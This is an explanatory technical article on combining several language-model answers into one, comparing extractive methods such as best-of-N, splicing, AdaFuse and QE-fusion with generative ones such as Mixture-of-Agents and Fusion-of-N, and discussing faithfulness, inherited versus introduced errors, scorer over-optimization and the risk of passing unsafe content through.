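# Combining several model answers into one by extraction or by generation, and the safety trade-offs

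## What does it mean to combine several model answers into one?

A large language model writes text one small piece at a time, usually picking each piece partly at random from the likely continuations. The same model can therefore give two different answers to the same question, and answers from two companies' models tend to differ more. Many systems use this variation by collecting several answers to one request and turning them into a single output. Each answer is called a candidate answer, and the component that produces the output is called the synthesizer. Papers also call it an aggregator, fusor, fuser or chairman.

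A synthesizer can combine candidate answers by extraction or by generation. Extractive synthesis uses only text copied from the candidates, either one whole answer or joined fragments. In generative synthesis, a model reads the candidates and writes a new answer, which may contain wording and claims that none of them had. The choice matters for safety because a candidate may be wrong or contain something the system should never output, and the two methods handle such material differently.

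### Why systems collect several answers

The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) gives the usual motive for combining outputs, which is to reduce the effect of individual errors and use the different strengths of different models. It adds that the gain tends to shrink with more models, while every further answer takes time and computation.

The candidate answers may all come from one model. In self-consistency, the best-known scheme, a system samples several chains of reasoning and returns the final answer that most of them reach. *Ensembling LLMs for AI-Augmented Cybersecurity Software Requirements Generation* (2026) classes this as output aggregation, which means combining complete responses without access to the models' internals. In *Compute as Teacher*, Jayalath, Goel and colleagues (2026) argue that a model's attempts differ precisely where it is unsure, so one attempt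 may contain a correct intermediate step and another the right conclusion.

Alternatively, each candidate comes from a different model. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing Multiple Large Language Models*, a survey, sort such systems by the moment at which the models meet. A router can pick one model before anything is written, the models can share the writing piece by piece, or each can finish its answer first. Only the last arrangement yields complete candidate answers. (The survey reserves "LLM fusion" for the merging of models' internal parameters, a different matter, though other papers use "fusion" for the combining of answers.)

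Short answers are easy to combine. If three attempts at a sum give 42, 42 and 41, a program can choose 42 by majority vote. Long answers almost never match word for word, so a program can't count votes in the same way, and giving the user all of them leaves the user to combine them. In *An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) collected three answers to each of 100 research questions, and the answers from one model, Claude Opus 5, averaged 5,333 words. A reader of three answers that long would have to work out which details belong together and whether two similar figures refer to the same year and population.

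### Four operations, from least to most freedom

| Operation | Kind of synthesis | What may appear in the output |
|---|---|---|
| Return one whole candidate | Extractive | The text of one candidate, unchanged |
| Splice fragments | Extractive | Passages or items from several candidates in a new combination, with no new wording |
| Rewrite under a rule | Generative | New wording, but only claims that the candidates make |
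| Write freely | Generative | New wording and new claims, including claims from the synthesizer's own training |

The simplest way to return a whole candidate is best-of-N, in which a model or rule scores each of N candidates and the system returns the one with the highest score. A judge model can also choose a candidate directly. In *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It* (2026), the judge sees the attempts in random order, and the prompt forbids it from writing its own answer. The software also enforces this limit, because the judge can only call a tool that accepts an attempt's number, and the software then copies that attempt's answer verbatim. *PoTRE* (2026) contains a looser version, in which a prompt tells the model to pick one answer and print its text. The model retypes the answer, and the prompt alone does not prevent it from changing a word.

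Splicing can produce answers that choosing one whole candidate cannot. Galat and Rizoiu (2026), in *Cost-Pragmatic Quality Gating and Selection-Fusion Multi-Model Combiners for BioASQ Phase A+/B*, illustrate this with a question whose correct answer is the list {A, C}. One model answers {A, B} and another {B, C}, so choosing either list gives only one of the two correct items. The union {A, B, C} contains both but also includes the wrong item B. They found the same trade-off on questions from BioASQ, a yearly contest in biomedical question answering. Joining the lists of three models raised recall, the share of correct items found, by 0.025, but one of the models alone still had the best F1 score, which also penalizes wrong items.

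Galat and Rizoiu trace their distinction to the older theory of combining classifiers, which separates rules that select one classifier's output from rules that sum or average several. Their distinction separates the first two rows of the table. Both rows are still extractive, because every item in the union already appeared in some candidate.

When a model writes the combined answer, what it may include depends on its instructions. A strict prompt might let the synthesizer state only what the candidates state, with minimal connecting words, and tell it to flag any conflict it cannot resolve. A model can break these rules. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) gave their own paper to five recent models and asked each for an abstract, explicitly banning claims that go beyond the text. They found errors in all five abstracts. One named Cohen's kappa as the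 measure of agreement between annotators, but the paper used Krippendorff's alpha. A test on a single document gives no error rate, but it shows that the third row of the table describes intended behavior, which instructions do not guarantee.

Free writing has no such restriction. *PoTRE* has one prompt for picking an answer and another, for finance questions, for combining the best parts of all candidates into a "Super-Answer".

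### What the terms mean in summarization, and what changes here

"Extractive" and "abstractive" come from text summarization. An extractive summary consists of sentences lifted from the document. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) describes an abstractive summary as one that expresses the content in the words of the summary's author. Abstractive summarization is the counterpart of generative synthesis. Early researchers valued abstraction mainly for making summaries coherent. In 1999, Jing and McKeown studied how people write summaries by paraphrasing and removing information.

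Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024), in *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*, turn the distinction between extractive and abstractive output into a five-point scale for answers that cite sources. Let u be a sentence and Q the quotations behind it. Extractive output is the quotation alone, u = Q. A quoted answer joins word-for-word quotations with a few connecting words. A paraphrase must carry the same information as its sources, written Q ⇔ u. An entailed sentence may carry less information than its sources but not more, Q ⇒ u. An abstractive sentence may also contain unsourced claims. Rewriting under a rule covers the paraphrased and entailed points, and free writing is the abstractive end.

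In practice, the line between extraction and generation is less clear. When Worledge and colleagues had GPT-4 answer in word-for-word quotations, they generated each answer ten times and kept the one with the fewest unquoted words. Even so, quotations made up only 82% of the words. A model asked to splice text together is likely to add some connecting words, and even phrases such as "therefore" or "in the same patients" can introduce a claim.

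The larger change is that the inputs no longer serve as the standard for judging the output. People normally judge a summary against its source document, but candidate answers are unverified model output and may contradict one another. The closest summarization task is the one DeYoung, Martinez and colleagues (2023) studied in *Do Multi-Document Summarization Models Synthesize?*, where a model must summarize conflicting reviews of a film or conflicting clinical trials of a treatment. They define what the summary should convey as a weighted mean, z = (1/n) Σ αⱼzⱼ, where zⱼ is the verdict of input j and αⱼ is its weight. If most critics disliked a film, a summary that sounds mixed is wrong even when every remark in it comes from a real review. The models they tested only partly succeeded at conveying the overall verdict, and their output changed too much with the order of the inputs and too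 little with the balance of opinion.

Averaging makes sense for critics' opinions, because the summary is meant to report the average opinion, but it makes much less sense for facts. If one candidate dates a treaty to 1987 and another to 1991, the average is a year that neither named. In a case about New Zealand's steel market that Wu and colleagues trace, the model that organized the candidates left a note about incompatible project quantities: "Do not combine into a false average without stating methods." Choosing the most common answer is a weak substitute, since models can share a mistake, and Wu and colleagues' instructions state that agreement among candidates does not establish truth.

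### Faithfulness and factual accuracy

Faithfulness is the degree to which the combined answer preserves what the candidate answers said, including their conditions and exceptions. It is separate from factual accuracy, which is whether the combined answer is true.

Researchers commonly test faithfulness one sentence at a time. Under the evaluation prompt in *Averaging Bias* (2026), a sentence passes only if the source directly supports, or trivially entails, every factual claim in it. This test catches unsupported additions but misses omissions. For example, if a candidate says "Most adults can take this drug. People with kidney disease should not," an output that keeps only the first sentence passes, even though it omits the exception. The definition above mentions conditions and exceptions because of such cases.

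Coverage is the share of the correct or required points in the candidates that also appear in the output. In Wu and colleagues' system, one model call organizes three candidates into notes and a second writes the answer from those notes. A separate judge model scored the answers against detailed checklists. The output met 99.1% of the requirements that all three candidates had met, 85.7% of those that two had met, and 51.1% of those that only one had met. An answer can therefore be faithful in every sentence and still miss about half of the requirements that only one candidate met.

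When two candidate answers contradict each other, the combined answer can't agree with both. It can report the disagreement, which is faithful to both, or give only one of the positions. Returning one whole candidate always does the latter, and although the copy is perfectly faithful to its original, it gives the user no hint that the other candidates differed.

Faithfulness and accuracy differ most clearly when all the candidates share a mistake. If three candidates name Sydney as the capital of Australia and the synthesizer writes Canberra, the output is accurate but unfaithful, because it contradicts every input. Such corrections are rare. Jayalath and colleagues had small models write a new answer from eight attempts at competition mathematics problems, and on about 1% of the problems the new answer was correct although all eight attempts were wrong. No method that selects among the eight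 answers could have produced it.

Measurements of factuality can also disagree. Liu and colleagues first checked general-audience summaries of research papers against the source paper alone. The human summaries scored 0.689, which was 0.052 below the average of five models. When the check also allowed evidence from the web, the human score rose to about the level it reached on the other datasets. The human writers had added true background that was not in the papers, and a check against the source alone counts that as error. Readers of a "factuality" score therefore need to know what the text was checked against.

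Researchers still disagree about whether a true addition is a fault. Maynez and colleagues, who note the lack of consensus, accept additions that improve a summary and agree with background knowledge. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (2025) leaves the question open and labels fabricated sentences separately from sentences that only outside knowledge supports. The case for allowing additions is stronger for candidate answers than for documents, since there is little reason to defer to an unverified answer. But no candidate supports the added claim, so a check against the candidates cannot distinguish a correction from an invention. In the summaries that Maynez and colleagues examined, over 90% of the additions from outside the source were false, although the models that wrote them were far weaker than today's.

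### Two origins of a false statement

A false statement in the combined answer is an inherited error if a candidate already contained it, and an introduced error if the synthesizer added it. Only an inherited error is faithful to a candidate. Better candidates, or a better choice among them, can reduce inherited errors, while reducing introduced errors takes tighter control of the writing.

A synthesizer that returns one candidate verbatim can inherit errors but cannot introduce any. Splicing verbatim fragments from several candidates can introduce errors, even when every fragment is true in its original context. If "It is safe for children", which one candidate wrote about one drug, follows another candidate's sentence about a different drug, the output makes a claim that neither candidate made. Maynez and colleagues describe a similar error in a summary that a model wrote in its own words.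 The news article mentioned Sadiq Khan, then a candidate for mayor of London, and also the office of mayor, and the summary called Khan a "former London mayor". They class errors that misuse material from the source as intrinsic, and those that bring in outside material as extrinsic.

### Unsafe content

Unsafe content is text that the system should not output even if it is true, such as working instructions for making a nerve agent or the home address of a private person. False content is a separate category, and some of it, such as a wrong date in a history answer, is usually harmless. Accuracy can be what makes text unsafe, as in a correct recipe for a poison. Some text is both unsafe and false, such as a dangerous and mistaken procedure for handling explosives, and correcting its mistakes might make it more dangerous.

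High coverage is undesirable when a candidate answer contains harmful material. If one candidate in five gives a dangerous recipe and the others refuse, a synthesizer that preserves every contribution will include the recipe. Leaving it out is correct, even though it is unfaithful to that candidate. High coverage is still desirable for useful information, such as a drug interaction that only one candidate mentions.

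A comparison of extraction and generation should therefore cover how faithful each method is to the candidate answers, which false statements it removes, keeps or adds, and whether it passes unsafe content from a candidate to the user. A method that does well on one of these may do badly on another.

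## How does an extractive synthesizer choose and join fragments?

The simplest extractive synthesizer is best-of-N. Let x be the request, y₁, …, y_N the candidates, and S the scorer, meaning the model or rule that rates each candidate. The output is

y* = argmax S(y, x), for y in {y₁, …, y_N}

where S(y, x) is the score of answer y to request x, and argmax means the candidate with the highest score. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the procedure as a search, since each further sample raises the chance that the pool contains a strong answer. The model that writes the answers needs no extra training, and almost any model will do. The weak point is S.

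### What can serve as the scorer

The usual scorer is a reward model, which developers train on human comparisons of answers so that it predicts how highly people would rate a new one. It reads one candidate at a time. Jiang, Ren and Lin (2023), in *LLM-BLENDER*, argue that this is a handicap when all the candidates are decent and differ only in a few words. Their alternative, PairRanker, reads the request together with two candidates and outputs a number sᵢⱼ, its confidence that candidate i is better than candidate j. It does this for every pair in both orders, because the order can change the result, and then adds up the comparisons:

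Sᵢ = Σⱼ (sᵢⱼ − sⱼᵢ)

Eleven candidates require 110 comparisons. A cheaper version keeps a current winner and compares it with each remaining candidate in turn, which takes ten.

Jiang and colleagues had eleven open models answer 5,000 test instructions, and ChatGPT ranked the answers by comparing them in pairs. PairRanker's choices had an average rank of 3.20, where lower is better. The best single model averaged 3.90 and a random choice 6.14. No people judged the answers, so the result shows agreement with ChatGPT's preferences. (PairRanker is half of a larger system. The other half, GenFuser, writes a new answer from the top three candidates.)

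A scorer can also measure agreement among the candidates instead of using a trained judge. *ModeX* (Choi and Li, 2026) extends majority voting to long answers in this way. It measures how much each pair of answers overlaps in single words, word pairs and word triples, using Jaccard similarity for each (the number of items two sets share divided by the number that appear in either). It then treats the answers as a network, with stronger links between more similar answers, and splits the network in two where the links are weakest. It keeps the larger group and repeats the split until no clean division remains. It outputs the answer with the greatest total similarity to the rest of the final group. An answer's score therefore depends on the other candidates in the pool.

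Choosing among sixteen candidates from a Llama model, ModeX solved 49.33% of the problems in a mathematics benchmark. Single answers were correct 38.75% of the time on average, and best-of-16 with a reward model solved 63.00%. On news summaries, ModeX and the reward model scored about the same. Agreement between candidates therefore helps identify good answers, but it was much less useful than a trained scorer on problems with a definite answer. Choi and Li name two causes of failure. A good answer in unusual words may not be chosen because it overlaps little with the others, and if the model tends to make a particular mistake, the largest group of answers may share it.

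### The ceiling on choosing whole answers

A scorer can only return an answer that is already in the pool, so it can't be right when every candidate is wrong. Toshniwal, Ficek and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N*, report this limit alongside the results of actual selectors. Their scorer is a reasoning model that reads all the candidates at once and outputs the number of the best one. On HMMT25, a set of competition mathematics problems, the small model Qwen3-1.7B was right 25.00% of the time with one attempt. At least one of its eight attempts was right on 53.33% of the problems, which is what a perfect selector would score. Majority voting also scored 25.00%, and the best selector in the comparison reached 38.75%.

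If the eight attempts were independent and each had a 25% chance of success, at least one would be right on 1 − 0.75⁸, or about 90%, of the problems. The real ceiling is far lower because the model fails on some problems nearly every time, and more samples do little to help with those. A better selector can also get so close to the ceiling that little improvement is possible. When the candidates came from the larger Qwen3-8B, the ceiling on the same benchmark was 56.67%, and a small selector that Toshniwal and colleagues trained for the task reached 56.25%.

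Choosing a single candidate is also limiting when each has a good part that the others lack, as in Galat and Rizoiu's example of the two lists. *Don't Rank, Combine! Combining Machine Translation Hypotheses Using Quality Estimation* (Vernikos and Popescu-Belis, 2024) gives the example of a headline about a fire at a French chemical plant. One translation uses "in" where another uses the more idiomatic "at", but the one with "at" wrongly says that the fire was "cleared". Either translation has a flaw, so removing both flaws requires splicing the two.

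### Splicing step by step

An extractive synthesizer first cuts each candidate answer into fragments, which may be sentences, list items or runs of a few words. It scores the fragments and selects some, for example the best one at each position or every one above a threshold. Several candidates often make the same point, so it then removes repetition. Finally, it orders the remaining fragments, most simply by keeping the position each had in its own candidate, and joins them with only spaces and punctuation.

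Removing repetition can delete one side of a contradiction. "The drug is safe in pregnancy" and "The drug is not safe in pregnancy" share six of seven distinct words, a Jaccard similarity of 0.86, so a splicer that measures word overlap might treat them as duplicates and drop one.

The choice of fragments has a similar weakness. Suppose that a user asks for a moon that probably has an ocean under its ice, and for the planet it orbits. Three candidates answer in two sentences each, and a scorer rates every sentence between 0 and 1:

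| Candidate | First sentence | Score | Second sentence | Score | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Europa probably has more water under its ice than all of Earth's oceans hold. | 0.9 | It is slightly smaller than Earth's Moon. | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| B | Enceladus has an ocean under its ice. | 0.7 | It orbits Saturn about every 33 hours. | 0.8 | 0.75 |
| C | Ganymede probably has an ocean under its ice. | 0.6 | It orbits Jupiter. | 0.7 | 0.65 |

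If an answer's score is the mean of its sentence scores, best-of-N returns B, which is correct and complete. Splicing joins the highest-scoring first sentence, from A, to the highest-scoring second sentence, from B, which raises the mean to 0.85. The output reads: "Europa probably has more water under its ice than all of Earth's oceans hold. It orbits Saturn about every 33 hours." In B, "It" referred to Enceladus, but here it refers to Europa, which orbits Jupiter. Splicing therefore introduced an error, although all six original sentences were true in context. Candidate C's "It orbits Jupiter" would have been true here, but it scored lower.

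The scorer rated each sentence in its original candidate, and the table doesn't measure how well two sentences fit together. Replacing "It" with "Enceladus" before the cut would keep the second sentence true, but the output would describe two moons and name the planet for only one of them. The edit would also go beyond copying. Another remedy is to score each complete spliced text. This example has nine combinations, but five candidates of ten sentences each allow 5¹⁰, or almost ten million. Practical splicers must therefore account for a fragment's surroundings without trying every combination.

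### AdaFuse: splicing during the writing

One solution is to join fragments before the answers are complete. In *AdaFuse* (Cui, Wei and colleagues, 2026), several models write a single answer together in rounds and compete to supply each short span. Each round starts from the text y that they have produced so far.

First, each model proposes a span that continues y. It writes one word, and its confidence is measured at the start of that word as the probability of the most likely token minus that of the second most likely. (A token is the small piece of text that a model writes at each step.) If the difference is at least 0.7, the model adds another word, up to three. Otherwise its span ends.

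Next, every model scores every span, including those that other models proposed. The score is the average negative log-likelihood, a measure of how surprising the span is to that model. For a span s with tokens z₁, …, z_T, the score from model k is

NLLₖ(s) = −(1/T) Σₜ log pₖ(zₜ | y, z₁, …, zₜ₋₁)

where pₖ is the probability that model k gives to a token after the text before it. Dividing by T keeps a longer span from losing merely because it has more tokens. The final score is the mean over all K models, F(s) = (1/K) Σₖ NLLₖ(s), and the span with the lowest F joins the text. Then the next round begins.

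Suppose that one model proposes "in Paris" and another proposes "near Lyon". The two models give "in Paris" scores of 0.3 and 0.9, for a mean of 0.6, and "near Lyon" scores of 1.5 and 0.4, for a mean of 0.95. The synthesizer chooses "in Paris" because its mean is lower, even though the second model gave "near Lyon" the better score.

In a German-to-English example from Cui and colleagues, the models took ten rounds to translate one sentence about Singapore. Some rounds added a single word, such as "where", and others a phrase, such as "very safe place". Varying the span length can change the answer. On one trivia question, AdaFuse with fixed-length spans gave the wrong name, "Terrence". When a confident model could propose two words at once, it produced the full correct name, "Kelly Reno", and AdaFuse selected that span.

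This design largely avoids the mistake in the moon example. A model that continues "Europa probably has more water…" has that sentence in its context, so its next proposal is likely to be about Europa. But each span is scored given only the text before it, so a span that looks likely now can commit the answer to a poor continuation, and no later round can remove it.

AdaFuse is only weakly extractive. It copies each span verbatim from one model's proposal, but it doesn't work from complete candidate answers, and each span has at most three words. Pieces that small can be combined into almost any claim, so copying protects much less than it does with whole sentences.

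AdaFuse averaged 63.23 on six benchmarks with a fixed pair of models, Mistral-7B and LLaMA-3.1-8B, compared with 57.92 for LLaMA alone. These tests did not use an optional step in which a model generates several alternative spans when its confidence is low. The gains were largest on factual questions. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the pair scored 79.15, below LLaMA's 81.05 alone, because Mistral is much weaker at mathematics and was weighted equally in every round. Adding a weaker fourth model to a group of three also lowered accuracy on one set of factual questions, from 42.63 to 40.55. The method needs the token probabilities of every model, which companies may not provide for closed models.

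### What a likelihood score measures

A low F means that the models assign a span high probability, but the span may still be false. Every model in the group can assign a higher probability to a common misconception in its usual wording than to a correct statement in unusual words. Averaging over models corrects one model's error only if the others do not share it.

The evidence on likelihood as a scorer is mixed. Jiang and colleagues compared PairRanker with a method that adds up the log-probabilities a separate language model gives to a candidate's words. That method's choices had an average rank of 7.00, worse than the 6.14 of a random pick. It has two flaws that AdaFuse avoids: it ignores the request, and it does not divide by length, so every extra word lowers the score. In Choi and Li's tests, however, picking the candidate with the lowest average uncertainty out of sixteen gave the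 Llama model a mathematics accuracy of 48.00%, nearly ten points above a single answer. Likelihood can therefore help identify correct answers, at least in mathematics.

### QE-fusion: splicing finished text

Two years before AdaFuse, Vernikos and Popescu-Belis developed a splicer for finished translations, QE-fusion. Its scorer is a quality-estimation metric, a model that reads the source sentence and a translation and predicts how good the translation is, without a human reference translation. The algorithm works as follows:

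1. Sample several translations of a sentence, score each one, and take the best as the base.
2. Compare the base with the other translations and mark every place where they differ.
3. At the first such place, swap in each alternative wording. Score every resulting sentence as a whole and keep the few best.
4. Do the same at each remaining place, then return the sentence with the highest score.

The third step accounts for each fragment's surroundings because the metric scores the fragment inside the complete new sentence. Keeping only a few sentences at each place makes the search practical, though it still took about five times as long as scoring the original candidates once. The unchanged base is also kept unless another sentence scores higher, so the result can never score worse on that metric than the best whole candidate.

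In nearly all tests, QE-fusion beat best-of-N using the same metric, usually by about one point on BLEURT, a separate measure of translation quality. With pools of five candidates, more than half of its outputs did not appear even among 200 samples from the same model, so splicing often produces translations that selection could not, even from a much larger pool. QE-fusion also lowered the share of badly defective translations in most comparisons, for instance from 3.6% to 3.1% when Llama 2 translated Chinese into English. All of these measurements are automatic, and human evaluation was still under way when the paper was published.

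Translation is a favorable case, however. All the candidates express the same source sentence, so fragments from two of them rarely concern different things, and the scorer can compare each splice with the source. Candidate answers to an open question may differ in content, as in the example of the three moons, and usually have no source text. A scorer that evaluates the whole splice could still detect the error of placing Europa in orbit around Saturn, but only if it has learned the correct fact.

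### Over-optimizing the scorer

Every method in this section picks the option with the highest score, and every scorer makes mistakes. An answer's score is S = q + e, where q is its real quality and e is the scorer's error. The highest score may come from high quality or from a large error in the answer's favor. A larger pool is more likely to contain a poor answer with a very large e. Researchers call this problem over-optimization or reward hacking.

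Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, measured the effect by sampling up to 512 answers per problem from a small Llama model and choosing with a reward model. On GSM8K, accuracy rose to 79.3%, then fell to 71.5% at N = 512. On BigBench-Hard, a set of hard reasoning tasks, it fell from a peak of 17.3% to 1.7%. These results come from one small model and one reward model, and with a better reward model, accuracy might not fall until N is larger. However, the danger is general. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) cites an earlier proof that best-of-N suffers from reward hacking once N is large.

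Splicing may make the problem worse, because a splicer that scores many combinations is in effect running best-of-N with a very large N. This is an inference, since Yu and colleagues tested only whole answers, and the results for QE-fusion are some evidence against it. QE-fusion stayed ahead of best-of-N on BLEURT, which it does not optimize, for every pool size from 5 to 200.

One remedy is to choose less strictly. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* studies a variant, Soft Best-of-n, that allows a setting anywhere between ordinary sampling and always taking the top score. Yu and colleagues instead subtract a penalty for unusual answers:

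S(y, x) = r(y, x) − λ·α(y, x)

Here r is the reward model's score, λ sets the strength of the penalty, and α measures how atypical the answer is. The value of α comes from the errors of a small network trained to reproduce the reward model's internal representation of ordinary answers. The network makes larger errors on answers unlike those it was trained on, which are the answers on which the reward model is least reliable. The penalty raised GSM8K accuracy at N = 512 from 71.5% to 81.1%.

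On BigBench-Hard, the same penalty raised accuracy at N = 512 only from 1.7% to 11.0%. Dropping the reward model and taking the most typical answer gave 22.1%, so the reward model lowered accuracy there. But typicality has the same weakness as agreement in ModeX. It gives a low score to a correct answer that few candidates resemble, but not to a mistake the model often makes.

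## How does a generative synthesizer write a new answer, and what does that gain?

A generative synthesizer receives a prompt with the user's request, the candidate answers and an instruction to combine them. It writes the output one token at a time, and each token depends on the whole prompt and the text so far. In the example of the three moons, it could write "Enceladus, which orbits Saturn, has an ocean under its ice," avoiding the stray "It" that spoiled the spliced answer. It could also write "Europa, which orbits Jupiter, probably has an ocean under its ice." That answer is complete and correct, but no candidate named Europa's planet, so the model would have taken that fact from its training.

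### From GenFuser to layers of models

GenFuser, part of Jiang and colleagues' LLM-Blender (2023), was an early synthesizer of this kind. It writes a new answer from the candidates that another model, PairRanker, ranks highest. Ranking first shortens GenFuser's input but excludes any correct detail that appears only in a low-ranked candidate. The two models must also be trained separately.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities*, instead used general-purpose models arranged in layers. In the first layer, several models, called proposers, answer the request x independently. Each model M in the next layer reads the request and the set Yₖ of all answers from the previous layer k, then writes its own answer, M(x, Yₖ). After the last layer L, one model, the aggregator A, writes the final answer, A(x, Y_L). Three layers of four proposers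 therefore need thirteen model calls, and a claim from the first layer may be rewritten three times before the user sees it.

This system used only open models and scored 65.1% on AlpacaEval 2.0, an automatic test in which a judge model compares a system's answers with a reference model's. OpenAI's GPT-4 Omni scored 57.5%.

In *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) questioned whether model variety caused such gains. Their alternative, Self-MoA, takes all its candidates from one strong model and relies on random variation between samples. It beat the mixed version on many popular benchmarks, particularly when the proposers differed in quality. Different models bring different knowledge, but each weak one lowers the average quality of the aggregator's input. Li and colleagues also identified cases in which mixing can help.

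### Fusion-of-N

Khairi, D'souza and colleagues (2025), in *Making, not Taking, the Best of N*, reduced the design to a single step. Their method, Fusion-of-N, has one layer of candidates and one writer, which they call the fusor. It comes from Cohere Labs, the research arm of the AI company Cohere, and Khairi and colleagues presented it as a poster at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. In the notation used for best-of-N,

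y* = F(x, Y)

where Y is the set of candidates and F is the fusor, an ordinary language model with no special training. The fusor can output any text, including a verbatim copy of one candidate if it judges that candidate the best throughout.

The prompt lists the candidates in random order. The fusor must first compare their content, language quality and responsibility, noting the strengths and weaknesses of each, and then write an answer that "combines the best aspects of each of them while avoiding the weaknesses." The prompt ends with an instruction to discard any unsafe or unethical candidate. The output contains the short comparison, followed by the answer in double brackets so that a program can extract it.

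In preliminary experiments, Khairi and colleagues found it important to tell the fusor to discard the worst parts as well as keep the best ones. They did not tune the prompt further, and they used the same English version for every task and language. A developer can change the fusor's behavior by editing the prompt, for example to set a tone or specify how readily to drop a whole candidate. Changing which answers a reward model scores highly normally requires new training.

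### What fusion gained

In the main experiments, Khairi and colleagues gave best-of-N and Fusion-of-N the same five candidates per request, so only the final step differed. An in-house reward model chose the winner for best-of-N. The fusor was Command A, a Cohere model with 111 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that roughly indicate a model's size). The candidates came either from Command A itself or from Aya Expanse 8B, a much smaller Cohere model. The test used difficult open-ended requests in 11 languages, and GPT-4o judged each answer against one from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

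With candidates from Command A, fusion won more of these comparisons than best-of-N in 9 of the 11 languages. Its lead was 9.6 percentage points in English and 9.5 in German, but only 0.4 in Japanese. It trailed by 1.0 in Arabic and 3.5 in Chinese. Its average lead was 3.8 points. With candidates from Aya, fusion led in every language, by about eight points on average.

The Aya comparison favors fusion because Command A, a far stronger writer than Aya, could improve Aya's text with its own, whereas the reward model could only choose among Aya's answers. Command A doesn't have this advantage when it writes both the candidates and the fused answer, so the smaller gain there is the better estimate of what fusion itself adds. Both results also depend on GPT-4o's preferences, and a fuller, better organized answer can win such a comparison even if it contains a false statement.

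Translation allows a stricter test because each source sentence has a human reference translation. Khairi and colleagues tested translation from English into ten languages and scored the outputs with XCOMET-XL, an automatic metric. They also used the references to find the best of the five candidates for each sentence, which is what a perfect selector would return. Fusion-of-N beat best-of-N in all ten languages, by 3.0 to 16.3 points. In German, Russian and Chinese it also beat the perfect selector, by 0.8 points in Chinese. No method that returns a whole candidate can do that, although Vernikos and Popescu-Belis had already shown that splicing candidates can produce translations outside the pool. Fusion-of-N's large lead over best-of-N may be partly because best-of-N picked candidates with a general reward model, not a metric designed for translation.

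The most informative result on factual questions comes from GeoFactX, a set of geography questions in five languages with answers that people have verified. Here each candidate came from a different model:

| Source of the answer | Correct answers on GeoFactX training questions |
|---|---|
| Command A (also the fusor) | 40.52% |
| Qwen3-235B | 41.06% |
| Gemma3-27B | 41.89% |
| Kimi-K2 | 46.62% |
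| DeepSeek-V3 | 48.89% |
| Best-of-N | 49.77% |
| Fusion-of-N | 58.56% |

Best-of-N did barely better than always using DeepSeek-V3, while fusion scored almost nine points higher than best-of-N. Command A had the lowest accuracy of the five models, so the fused answers can't all have been the ones it would have given alone. It was evidently better at recognizing or assembling a correct answer from the other models' answers than at producing one itself. The result does not show that fusion often finds answers that no candidate had, because five models that are each right less than half the time, on partly different questions, will often produce at least one correct answer that a better selector could choose.

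The fused answers also received a higher average score from the reward model, 7.86 against 7.11 for the candidates that best-of-N picked. Best-of-N picks the highest-scoring candidate in the pool, so the fusor's answers scored higher on average than the best candidates, even though the fusor never saw the reward model's ratings. The reward model can be wrong, however, so a higher score does not guarantee a better answer.

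Fusion also needs fewer candidates than best-of-N. In tests on four languages, fusion raised the win rate against Gemini 2.5 Pro by 6 points with just two candidates, while best-of-N needed four for a similar gain. Both methods leveled off after about seven. The final step partly offsets this saving, because the fusor must read all the candidates together and write a full answer.

Fused answers can also be used to train another model. Khairi and colleagues trained a 111-billion-parameter model on fused answers, and it won 46.3% of comparisons with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The same model won 43.8% when trained on answers selected by best-of-N. A 7-billion-parameter model did not benefit from fused answers on open-ended requests. It won 17.1% of comparisons with the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro when trained on fused answers and 17.8% when trained on selected ones.

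### Where fusion does worse

On MGSM, a set of 250 grade-school mathematics problems in several languages, best-of-N was slightly more accurate than fusion in six of the seven languages tested. The largest gap was in Chinese, where best-of-N solved 92.8% and fusion 90.0%, a difference of seven problems. In German, fusion solved one more problem than best-of-N. A synthesizer has little to combine when a problem has one correct number, since joining parts of two solutions does not usually make a better one. Reward models also tend to be well trained for mathematics. Khairi and colleagues suggest that a fusor may need specialized training in mathematics, and they cite other work in which such training succeeded.

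Small models are poor at fusing answers. Khairi and colleagues tested Gemma-3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters and Command A as both scorers and fusors. A scorer read one candidate at a time and marked it from 1 to 5, while a fusor read all five candidates and wrote a new answer. The smaller models did better as scorers, and fusion did better than scoring only at larger sizes. Moving from the 27-billion model to Command A raised fusion's win rate by another 5.5 points, but Command A is from a different model family as well as being larger, so size may not explain the whole gain. Smaller models probably do worse at fusion because it requires comparing several long texts and then writing something better than any of them, which is harder than marking one text.

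The order of the candidates in the prompt has a small effect on how much each contributes to the new answer. When all five came from the same model, the first and second contributed the most text, even though the system had shuffled them and there was no reason to expect any of them to be better. Shuffling randomizes which candidates benefit but does not remove the bias, so an important point can still lose influence because its candidate appeared fourth.

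Fusion helped more in English than in most other languages. Khairi and colleagues think the skills it requires may be less developed in the others, and they suggest that best-of-N might be the safer choice for languages with little training data.

### Whether to mix models

Khairi and colleagues reply to the Self-MoA objection with a test of different candidate pools. They used 1,000 requests in ten languages and measured how often the output beat an answer from Gemini 2.5 Flash:

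| Candidate pool | Fusion-of-N | Best-of-N |
|---|---|---|
| One candidate from each of five models | 65.4% | 61.0% |
| The same, with Gemma3-27B replaced by a 4-billion version | 65.0% | 60.9% |
| Four models, without Kimi-K2 | 62.9% | 60.2% |
| Five candidates from DeepSeek-V3 alone | 59.0% | 58.9% |

Including a weaker model in the pool lowered fusion's result by only 0.4 points, while drawing every candidate from one model lowered it by 6.4 points and left almost no advantage over best-of-N. Replacing Command A with DeepSeek-V3 as the fusor lowered the result by just 1.5 points, to 63.9%. Khairi and colleagues conclude that weak candidates do little harm to fusion and that variety in the pool is worth having.

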